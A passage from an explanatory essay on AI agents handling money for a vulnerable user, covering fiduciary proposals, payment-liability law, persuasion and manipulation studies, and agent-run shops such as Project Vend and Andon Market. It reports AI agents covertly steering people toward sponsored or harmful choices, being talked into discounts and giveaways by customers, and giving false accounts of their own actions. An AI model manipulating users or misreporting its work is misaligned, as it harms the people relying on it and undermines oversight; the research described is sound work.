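The proposals would cover different machines. Suppose a talkative companion persuades the widow to take out an expensive insurance policy, and she buys it herself by telephone. Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply their duty only when an agent acts with authority she has delegated, so this sale might fall outside it. Marks and Erickson would be more likely to cover it, because the machine won her trust as an adviser. A silent program that pays her bills fits Genasci Smith and colleagues' proposal because it handles her money, but Marks and Erickson would be less likely to cover it, because it has done little to present itself as a trusted friend.

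For companion machines, the gap in the Stanford proposal is the more worrying one, because a machine that talks to a user every day can serve its maker through advice alone. But under Marks's approach, a company could try to avoid the duty by having its machine say very little about what it does for the user, even though she might rely on it just as much.

### Conflicting duties, proof and cost

Lina Khan and David Pozen argued against information fiduciaries in 2019 on the grounds that directors of a company that profits from its users' data couldn't serve both users and shareholders. Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that banks and hospitals already manage such conflicts, and that duties to clients and patients sometimes override duties to shareholders. Their answer works better for a company that charges for its service than for one whose income depends on steering people.

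A conflict between two users is harder to avoid. Suppose the widow and her nephew both have machines from the same maker, and the machines work out the terms of the 5,000-pound loan. The maker would owe loyalty to both, but she would benefit from a high interest rate and early repayment, while he would benefit from a low rate and later repayment. A solicitor in that position would normally have to decline to act for one of them. The company could keep the two machines' information separate and tell both users about the conflict, or it could limit the machines to writing down terms that the two people had agreed themselves. The second arrangement is safer, and probably better for the family.

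Somebody also has to decide what loyalty requires when the user wants something unwise. In agency law, a human agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions, so a loyal machine would pay for the church roof even if it calculated that she couldn't easily afford it. Erickson's best-interests standard gives the machine more room to object. He would let it warn a user about vaping while still answering her question, and have it refuse only egregious requests, but he admits that the line is hard to draw. For a woman who can still make the decision, the agency version is better because it protects her from the company without giving the company power over her.

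Proof may be the most serious difficulty. The user doesn't know about the $425 offer, and the company holds the records. Asking the agent to explain itself may not help, since Desai and Riedl warn that such explanations don't always match how a model reached its output. Under Kolt's presumption she wouldn't have to prove a motive, but she would still need a reason to complain.

A regulator could test for disloyalty without knowing anyone's motive. It could send an agent thousands of identical requests, vary only which seller pays a commission, and see whether the agent's choices change. If the agent picked a given seller 50% of the time without a commission and 80% with one, at the same price and quality, the company would need to explain the difference. Genasci Smith and colleagues likewise think private lawsuits would be too weak on their own. They want companies to report harmful incidents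 to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, and they want credentials that show a bank or shop which company runs an agent and what its user has authorised.

Loyalty also costs money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a maker earns 60 pounds a year in commissions from the widow's purchases and would charge her 5 pounds a month more if it had to give them up. She gains if the commissions had led to choices that cost her 100 pounds a year, but loses if those choices had cost her only 20. Erickson points out that law firms and medical practices operate under such duties. But many people can't afford a lawyer, and a free machine with conflicts of interest may serve a poor user better than a loyal one she can't pay for.

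The duty's name could also mislead her. A machine whose maker owes her loyalty can still misread a bill, or follow a hidden instruction that its maker tried hard to block. Wheeler and colleagues' survey linked trust to delegation, so a "fiduciary" label might lead her to raise her spending limits even though the risk of error was no lower. A duty of loyalty would help someone more if she kept her limits where they were.

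### What regulators already require

On 9 March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a research paper and guidance for businesses. Under the guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the software. A business that breaks the law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's note *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026), the CMA's new powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 apply to conduct by AI agents as they do to conduct by people. Those powers allow the CMA to fine companies without going to court first.

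One example in the guidance resembles the $450 purchase. A business offers an AI agent that finds and recommends the cheapest deals matching a customer's preferences. The business should disclose how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers, and the results should match what the customer asked for. If she asked for the cheapest deal, recommending the $450 offer would not meet that last requirement. If she asked only for something under $500, the business might comply by clearly disclosing its link with the seller. Consumer law requires fair treatment and honest information, which is a lower standard than loyalty.

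The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) found that most consumer AI had so far worked as a tool, with people still coordinating and acting themselves. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, the paper's concerns include people losing control of purchases they delegate and "dark patterns", which are designs that serve a company's commercial aims at the user's expense. The CMA belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) with the regulators for finance, data protection and communications. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published on 31 March, expressly does not set policy. The web page for *Agentic AI and consumers* records a joint statement of 30 October 2026 in which the four regulators set out how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

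English courts might hesitate to go further without legislation. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled on the cases of three car buyers whose dealers had taken commission from lenders for arranging their loans. It held that the dealers owed the buyers no fiduciary duty, because each dealer was pursuing its own interests in the sale and hadn't undertaken to put the customer first. One buyer still won under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which protects borrowers from unfair relationships with lenders. His lender had paid a very large commission that nobody had properly disclosed. A retailer's shopping agent looks rather like the car dealer, but Marks's argument would have a better chance with a machine that a company advertises as working only for its user.

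The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI agents. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act of June 2026 would require providers to register with the FTC and would forbid their agents to benefit the provider to the user's detriment. It was still a discussion draft when Genasci Smith and colleagues wrote in August. The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, but its AI cases so far have mostly concerned exaggerated advertising.

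### Powers of attorney and trusts

Under English law, the widow can't appoint her machine as her attorney. A lasting power of attorney lets someone manage her affairs, even after she loses the capacity to manage them. Section 10 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires the attorney to be an adult or, for property and financial affairs only, a trust corporation (a company qualified to act as a trustee). The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which about thirty American states have adopted, also requires a "person", which includes companies but not software.

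A company could therefore hold power of attorney in some cases and use a machine to do the work. Under the American act, it would have to act in good faith, within its authority and in line with what it knew of the user's reasonable expectations. Unless the document said otherwise, it would also have to act loyally for the user's benefit, avoid conflicts of interest and keep records. These duties are already close to what supporters of a duty of loyalty want, but few users sign such a document when they download an app.

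If the widow appoints her daughter instead, the daughter may use a machine to pay the bills and keep the accounts. An English attorney can't normally let somebody else make the decisions the donor chose her to make, unless the power of attorney allows it. Paying a known electricity bill automatically is probably administration, but letting software decide whether to sell the house would be very hard to defend.

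A trustee holds legal title to property for the benefit of others, and software can't own anything. If a will named a machine as trustee, a court would normally appoint a person or company in its place, because courts don't let a valid trust fail for lack of a trustee. O'Hara's idea of a companion that administers trust funds would work only if a human or corporate trustee used the machine and remained responsible. The Trustee Act 2000 lets English trustees delegate many functions to agents, but they must keep the arrangements under review. Rhee's condition that AI managers have legal personhood also applies to trustees.

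### Who bears the loss from a payment

An agent's purchase usually binds its user. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no human reviewed what it did. The official comments treat the software as a tool of the person who uses it. Whether she can get her money back from the bank is a separate matter and depends mainly on whether she authorised the payment.

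The Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects Americans against debit card and bank transfers that another person makes without actual authority and that bring the customer no benefit. If a customer's card is stolen, she loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and at most $500 if she takes longer. If she fails to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, the Act no longer protects her from later transfers.

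These limits don't apply if she gave the other person her card or password herself. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, which implements the act, a customer who gives a relative access is fully liable if the relative exceeds her instructions, until she tells the bank to stop accepting payments from the relative. A bank could argue that the same rule applies when she gives access to an AI agent's maker. Credit cards come under the Truth in Lending Act, which limits her liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority", so who pays may depend on agency law.

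Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the customer consented in the way she had agreed with her bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and she bears at most £35 of the loss. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or if she failed, intentionally or through gross negligence, to keep her security details safe.

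Since October 2024, British payment firms have also had to reimburse many people whom fraudsters trick into making bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. Those rules concern the deception of a consumer and don't address what happens when a fraudster deceives only her machine.

| What happens | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| She approves the $450 purchase, then learns of the $425 offer | She authorised it, so she bears the loss | The same |
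| A thief steals her card and uses it | The bank bears most of it, if she reports it in time | The bank bears all but £35, unless she was grossly negligent |
| The agent exceeds a limit that only its maker knows about | Probably her loss on a debit card; on a credit card it depends on authority | Open to dispute, because the bank may have received a valid approval |
| A hidden instruction makes the agent pay a stranger | Unclear | Unclear |

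Riedl and Desai are fairly optimistic about mistakes, because a card issuer can often reverse a payment when a customer says her agent exceeded its authority. The issuer may well do so as a courtesy or under the card network's rules. Her legal right is narrower, and it does not cover the $25 payment, because that was within her limit.

Banks' terms usually forbid customers from sharing passwords. An agent that logs in with the widow's password looks to the bank like the widow, so the bank can't tell when the agent exceeds her instructions. Under Regulation E, American banks can't use a customer's carelessness to increase her liability beyond the legal limits, but they can argue that she handed over access. A British bank might call sharing the password gross negligence, although that would be harsh if she had followed a well-known company's instructions.

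She is safer with a provider that the British financial regulator has authorised to start payments from customers' accounts. If such a provider makes an unauthorised payment, her bank must refund her first and can then recover the money from the provider if the provider was at fault. She should set her spending limit with the bank or card network as well as in the machine's settings. If the bank has agreed not to pay more than 50 pounds without her approval, it will have a much harder time claiming that she consented to 300.

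She may also have a claim against the maker. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that supplies a service to a British consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and can't exclude that duty in its terms. If the machine pays her electricity bill twice because it was badly designed, she can claim for the loss. But the act gives her this right only if she has a contract with the business, which she may not have if a public agency supplied the machine. The act also doesn't require the maker to put her interests before its own, so a carefully built machine could still choose the supplier that pays its maker the most.

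## How far robots sway the people they live with

Spending caps, overnight delays and the rules on unauthorised payments all treat the widow's approval as her own decision. Whether it is her own is less certain if the machine asking for it has also talked her into it. Young (2021) warns in *Danger! This robot may be trying to manipulate you* that the human-like design that helps social robots communicate can also make them "dangerously persuasive".

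A suggestion can change a person's mind without replacing her judgement. If a machine tells her that her fixed tariff ends on Friday and she switches supplier, it has influenced her, but she has still weighed a good reason and made the decision herself. Whether her consent is her own depends on how a machine influences her as well as how strongly. Researchers have studied a robot's authority, how much people like it, whether it takes their advice, and what information it has about them.

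### Authority

In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) found that a robot was less persuasive when it was in charge than when it was a helper, even though people tend to obey authorities such as doctors and teachers. They gave 32 volunteers attention and memory tasks with Pepper, a humanoid robot. For half the volunteers, Pepper was the experimenter and invited them into a room with nobody else in it. For the other half, Saunderson ran the session and introduced Pepper as a helper. Everyone gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer, so the researchers could measure how far the suggestion had moved them.

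Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that the robot Pepper was about 60% persuasive with both men and women when it acted as a helper. When it acted as the experimenter, it persuaded about 25% of the men and 45% of the women. Saunderson thinks people may not accept a robot as a legitimate authority because they have no history with it and little in common. Each group had only 16 people, aged 18 to 41, so the gap between men and women depends on a few volunteers.

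Pepper also persuaded people more when it offered money for correct answers than when it took money away for wrong ones. According to U of T Engineering News, the rewards came before the penalties. If that was the order for everyone, some of the difference may reflect people growing tired of the robot's advice.

In a household, then, a machine that gives orders may be easier to resist than one that offers to help. Saunderson advises designers to make robots collaborative rather than dominant, which is sensible for a robot that reminds someone to take her medicine. But the same manner would also help a robot sell her insurance. Wilks's discreet Victorian companion might be more persuasive than a bossy one, so a modest manner alone does not protect the widow.

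### Likeability

In an earlier experiment, Saunderson compared ways a robot could ask for help. Emotional appeals, such as "I'll be sad if you don't help me with this", worked better than rational ones, such as a claim that the robot could count perfectly. Popular Science reports that participants knew the robot had no such feelings but were still more likely to do what it asked. This is a good reason to forbid emotional appeals, which ElliQ's code already bans in selling.

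People will give money to robots that have not asked for it. *Dictator game decisions with robot recipients* (Dev, de Kleijn and Mukherjee, 2026) used a game in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. In four studies, 451 people in India and the Netherlands decided how much to give each of 18 robots. How likeable, human-like and socially capable they found a robot predicted how much they gave it. Offers of real and imaginary money differed, much as they do between people, who are more likely to give nothing when the money is real. Studies with imaginary money may therefore overstate how much a likeable machine could get someone to give.

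Likeability does not protect a robot from losing people's trust when it makes obvious mistakes. *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment published in *Science Robotics*. Fifty young men talked and made decisions with a robot called Pepper, which sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted them or pushed illogical suggestions. Pepper nodded, gestured and made eye contact with some of the men and stayed still with the others.

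Errors reduced the men's trust in the robot and its influence on them whether or not it was expressive, despite the article's headline. But the men reacted differently when the expressive robot made errors: their levels of oxytocin, a hormone linked to social bonding, rose, and those with the highest levels trusted the robot least and took its advice least often. Ayaz and colleagues think people treat an expressive robot's mistake as bad behaviour and a motionless robot's mistake as a malfunction.

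This is somewhat reassuring, though people in other experiments have followed obviously faulty robots. Anybody would notice an interruption, but the widow won't notice that her machine has left out a cheaper tariff, so a polite and fluent machine could give her biased advice for years without losing her trust.

### Reciprocity

People listen more to those who listen to them. Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring (2018), in *Reciprocity of social influence*, measured this with a simple task. Twenty participants estimated where a dot had appeared on a screen, saw a partner's estimate and could then move their own answer towards it. The measure was

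influence = distance moved towards the partner's answer / distance between the two answers

so 0 means ignoring the partner and 1 means adopting the partner's answer. On some turns the partner revised its answer instead. The participants believed their partners were people in other rooms, but a program produced all the answers. One "partner" moved a long way towards the participant's estimates, while another mostly ignored them. Both were equally accurate.

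Participants took more advice from the partner who took theirs. They also liked that partner better, rating it 7.64 out of 10 compared with 5.94 for the stubborn one, although they rated the two as about equally accurate. When Mahmoodi and colleagues told participants in a later experiment that the partner was a computer, this reciprocity disappeared, although participants followed the supposed computer more overall, with an average influence of 0.42 compared with 0.34 for a supposed person.

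A humanoid robot might fall somewhere between a person and a computer in how much it sways people. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, asked 50 people to judge lengths on a screen. Half first met iCub, a childlike robot that waved, introduced itself and said they would play a game together. These participants then worked in another room, where they couldn't see the robot. The other half were told their partner was a computer. The same program produced both partners' answers, which were more accurate than the participants' own. Average influence was 0.35 for the robot and 0.26 for the computer, so people gave more weight to identical answers when they believed a robot had produced them.

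The participants and their partners then took turns making the final decision. When the robot relied heavily on participants' estimates, their own first estimates became less accurate. Zonca and colleagues take this to mean that participants had lost confidence in the robot and were no longer learning from its answers. Yet in their final decisions, which they thought the robot could see, participants moved towards its answers as much as before. Zonca and colleagues suggest that people were unwilling to show their doubts to a robot that had taken their advice, but they inferred this from the pattern of answers and did not ask participants about it.

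Unlike in the human pattern, people followed the compliant robot no more than the stubborn one, so taking the widow's advice may not make a machine more persuasive. People's politeness towards machines is the greater danger. *Robots can be companions, caregivers, collaborators — and social influencers* (Saunderson, 2021) describes a 1990s Stanford experiment in which people criticised a computer less when they used that computer to give their feedback than when they used another one across the room.

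If the widow is similarly polite, she may approve a purchase because refusing feels rude after the companion has spent the morning finding it. Her bank's app could prompt her for approval instead, while the companion stays silent. This is a simple precaution, although nobody in these experiments tested it with payments.

### Knowledge of the person

A companion machine has far more information about its user than a laboratory robot has about a participant it has just met. In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) connected the robot Pepper to a language model so that it could generate its own arguments. Twelve people with an average age of 29 divided 100 imaginary Swiss francs among three charities, 20 lessons among school subjects, and 400 grams of food among the ingredients of a meal. Each time, the robot argued for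 the option the person had given the least.

The robot persuaded people in 22 of 36 attempts (61%), and was most successful with the meal (nine of twelve). It usually asked for something small, such as moving ten francs. One participant said the robot was not persuasive at all, though she had followed all three of its suggestions. People may therefore be poor judges of how much a machine has influenced them, which matters if a company uses satisfaction surveys to defend its product.

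The experiment was a pilot, and Vonschallen and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from it. Even if the 36 attempts had been independent, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 77%, and they were not independent, because each person accounted for three of them. Pepper succeeded in nine of twelve attempts when it wore a jacket and glasses and its instructions mentioned them, and in six of twelve without the clothes or any mention of them. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in five. The experiment also did not compare Pepper with a leaflet or a human adviser making the same case.

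All twelve participants thought the robot would be more persuasive if it knew more about them. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) builds a theory around this idea and cites experiments in which messages tailored to people's personality, politics or moral outlook influenced them more than general ones. The theory is plausible, but those experiments did not involve a machine that had spent years in somebody's home.

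Suppose the widow's machine recommends the loan and mentions that her nephew drove her to the hospital every week. That is true and relevant, and a human friend might well say the same. But if the machine also knows that he was slow to repay an earlier loan and leaves that out, it gives her a misleading picture of the decision, even though everything it told her is accurate.

### Arguments in quantity

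The largest experiments used typed conversation without a robot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional fundraisers in 18,978 conversations. In one experiment, participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. After the chat, they could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

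Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same people another £1. Neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much of it they donated.

The experiments on political opinions suggest why the AI did so well. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and replied in under a second. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People were also poor at telling when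 their partner had made things up.

A robot would take about two minutes to say 294 words aloud, and the widow would probably interrupt it. It may therefore lose much of this advantage in a single conversation. But it talks to her many times a day, so it could spread its claims over a week.

### From the laboratory to a shared home

None of these experiments measured what a robot at home can persuade someone to do with her savings. Participants risked a bonus, a few coins or nothing at all, so the figure of 21 pence in the pound doesn't show that an AI could talk the widow out of a fifth of her money. People usually take more care over 5,000 pounds, and many ask someone else. But an expensive decision can also be unfamiliar, and the widow may know less about selling a house than about her electricity bill and rely more on advice.

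The effect of years of living together is just as hard to predict. Vonschallen and colleagues' participants said they trusted the robot more after each of the three tasks, but an hour with a new robot is a poor guide to three years with it. Familiarity could make a user more trusting, or simply bored. The robot would also have more time to make mistakes, which would reduce its influence whenever she noticed them.

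Influence fades if it isn't reinforced. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months after they had discussed politics, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. This fading may offer little protection against a companion machine, which can repeat its case every day and needs to persuade a widow only once to sell her house.

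Delaying a large payment overnight protects a person less if her companion machine raises it again at supper and at breakfast, because she gets more persuasion and not much time to think. During the delay, the machine should answer questions about the payment but not bring it up, and the approval screen could suggest that she call somebody.

Most participants in the robot experiments were young adults, so the evidence also has a gap on older people. Nejat told Popular Science about taking robots to older people in hospitals, care homes and private houses. These people did everything the robot asked and then said, "I enjoyed it, but the robot's not for me." This is a researcher's recollection rather than a measurement, and the requests had nothing to do with money. Still, it suggests that older people's doubts about robots, which Berridge and colleagues found in their survey, may not stop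 them from doing what a robot asks.

It is fairly clear from the evidence that machines can change what people choose, often without seeming pushy, but the size of the effect on someone like the widow is unknown. That uncertainty is a good reason to keep a companion from both recommending a large payment and collecting her approval for it, because separating the two has little downside.

### Persuasion and manipulation

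*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion as open guidance through logical arguments and ethical appeals, and manipulation as covert influence in pursuit of a hidden aim, often by exploiting someone's biases or emotional weaknesses for personal gain.

In one experiment, 233 people considered imaginary problems, some about purchases and some about emotional conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some people discussed the problems with a neutral AI agent, others with an agent instructed to steer them towards a harmful option. On the purchases, about 61% of those who talked to the manipulative agent shifted towards a harmful option, compared with 28% for the neutral one. The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, so the size of the gap is a little uncertain. Giving the manipulative agent a list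 of psychological tactics made hardly any difference to how many people it misled.

In the financial problems, 87% of participants still called the manipulative agent helpful. Sabour and colleagues were ethically right to screen out people whose health might make them vulnerable to distress, but their study therefore doesn't show how someone with a failing memory would have done.

The definition works well for an agent with a secret sponsor but less well in other cases. A robot that says it will be sad if the widow refuses is open about its aim, but it gives her a false reason. A machine that frightens her into eating properly gains nothing, but it still bypasses her judgement. A better test is whether she would stand by her decision if she knew what the machine was trying to achieve and how.

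Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro came close to running that test in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). The researchers had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue after secretly marking a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so random choices would have produced a sponsored book 20% of the time. Participants who noticed a bias named the books they thought were promoted, and the detection score in the table is the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

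| How people chose their book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

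The labels made no statistically significant difference to how many people chose a sponsored book. This supports Genasci Smith and colleagues' doubts about disclosure. Hiding the attempt to persuade made the chatbot less effective, though it was still much more effective than search.

Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and about a third kept the book. Salvi and colleagues then told them which books had been sponsored and let them choose again. In the three groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade people, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Most people stood by their choice, which suggests that the choice was still largely their own.

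The test has a weakness, though, because the chatbot might already have made people want the book by the time they learned about the sponsorship. The same could happen to the widow if her machine spent a year praising life in a care home and then asked whether she still endorsed the sale of her house. For a decision that big, it would be better to ask her before the machine has said much, write down her answer, and compare it with what she says later. If she has changed her mind, as she is free to do, somebody should ask her why.

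### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law already prohibits the worst cases. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned companies from selling or using an AI system that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only when the system materially distorts the person's behaviour, or is meant to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to that person or someone else. A separate ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead to similar harm. A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

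The ban on exploiting vulnerability doesn't require deception. A machine that kept bringing up an expensive insurance policy in the evenings, when its 82-year-old user was most confused, could break the law even if everything it told her was true. Under the Act's preamble, harm can be financial and can build up over time, and the company need not have intended it. The preamble also states that ordinary lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself.

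Some cases would be hard to decide. An energy tariff that overcharges a user by three euros a month may never amount to significant harm. Loneliness is not on the list, so a lonely man of 50 in good health would have to argue that it is part of his social situation or rely on the separate ban on manipulative techniques. The nephew who plants a false promise in his aunt's machine would probably escape Article 5, because the Act does not regulate people who use AI for purely personal purposes, though he could still be guilty of fraud. The widow lives in England, where the Act does not apply, so she would have to rely on consumer law.

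Proving that a machine distorted anyone's behaviour is also difficult, since a single purchase is rarely enough evidence. A regulator could adapt the test for hidden commissions by using randomly chosen groups of people, as Salvi and colleagues did. A jump from 26.8% to 61.2% would be strong evidence that the machine's instructions had changed what people bought. The regulator would still have to show that the purchases did significant harm, and that the machine had exploited its users' age or disability rather than merely persuaded them.

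## How agents have handled real money, and how people have steered them

The nephew has to fool his aunt's machine before he can fool her. The best evidence of how easily people can fool such agents comes from businesses, because a few companies have let agents run shops with real money and described what went wrong. Households have had these agents for less time, and their losses rarely become public.

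### A shop in Anthropic's office

In the spring of 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payments. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the agent's instructions, under which it was to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

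Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It could search the web, keep notes, change the prices at the checkout and chat with customers, who were Anthropic employees. It couldn't make payments itself, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge and, without telling the agent, also played the wholesaler.

The shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and it refused requests for dangerous goods. But when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It kept charging $3 for a Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free. When employees began ordering cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal,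 it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost.

Customers needed no technical skill to steer Claudius. They asked for discount codes in chat messages, and it handed out many, then let other people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

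Claudius could also act on false information when nobody had lied to it. On 31 March it referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. The next day it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes later recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. A companion machine with this fault could remind the widow of a promise that neither she nor her nephew had mentioned.

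Claudius took its largest loss when it bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, even though a person checked its purchases. Whoever agreed to the purchase may have seen nothing wrong with it, because the mistake was the selling price. Similarly, a widow who approves every payment can still lose money through decisions that involve no payment, such as selling her furniture too cheaply or letting an insurance policy lapse.

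The shop has since improved. In December a second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported that it rarely had a loss-making week and had opened branches in New York and London. Newer models ran it, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and they had better tools. Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item, keep records of customers and orders, and collect the money before it ordered anything. Anthropic also made it look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counts this procedure among the most effective changes, so the newer models explain only part of the improvement.

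Adding a second agent helped less. Anthropic made it the shop's chief executive, named it Seymour Cash, and had it set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of each item. Anthropic thinks the shop may have begun to make money despite its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, so a family that wants a second opinion on the widow's payments should get it from a person, or at least from a very different system.

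Employees could still talk the newer models into mistakes. One proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When staff were choosing a name for the chief executive, another employee claimed, without evidence, that everyone in his part of the company had voted for the same one. Claudius accepted this and, after more prompting, announced that an employee called Mihir had become the actual chief executive. This resembles the nephew's trick, because in both cases the agent relies on one person's claim about what somebody else wants.

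Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test a machine in their newsroom. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says that the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock and that it went bankrupt. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* quotes the newspaper's account, in which the machine gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish. The reporters tried much harder to manipulate the machine than ordinary customers would, but someone who wanted the widow's savings would probably try even harder.

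### A boutique and a café in 2026

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines with total sales of more than $14,000 and had used six different models, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The company has since given agents larger businesses to run. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna a company credit card and $100,000. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff.

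Luna's shop has not made a profit. Early visitors found many candles and no price tags, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders called that unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop was down about $13,000 in the spring, and by September only $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left. These figures show that Luna is not yet a good shopkeeper, but they don't show how much worse it is than a person. The rent is high, many new shops lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs has no similar shop with a human manager for comparison.

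Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, explains that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs formally employs the staff so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent's judgement alone. For a household, the forgetting is more worrying than the dismissal, because an agent that forgets a rule it wrote could also forget a limit that the widow set. This is another reason for her to set the limit with her bank.

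Other reports about Luna are mixed. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists false statements about what Luna had done in the shop and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. It is an entry in a database of AI incidents whose summaries are AI-generated. But in an *IEEE Spectrum* article that Slashdot quotes, a clerk at the shop called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when employees need time off.

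Andon Labs put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona handled the paperwork well. It read the lease, listed urgent tasks such as registering the food business, and advertised for baristas. It interviewed candidates by phone and made the job offers itself, as Fortune (2026) reported. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* adds that one customer paid Mona $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry renamed after it for three months.

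Mona was much worse at tasks that required knowing how a kitchen works. It ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff thought they would explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) also mentions 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes that Mona ordered for fresh sandwiches. When Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported on the café, it had taken in more than $5,700, but less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000. Much of that budget had gone on setting up. Mona's record is fairly encouraging for the widow's bills and forms, which are mostly paperwork, but less so for decisions about her care at home.

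### Agents that bargain with each other

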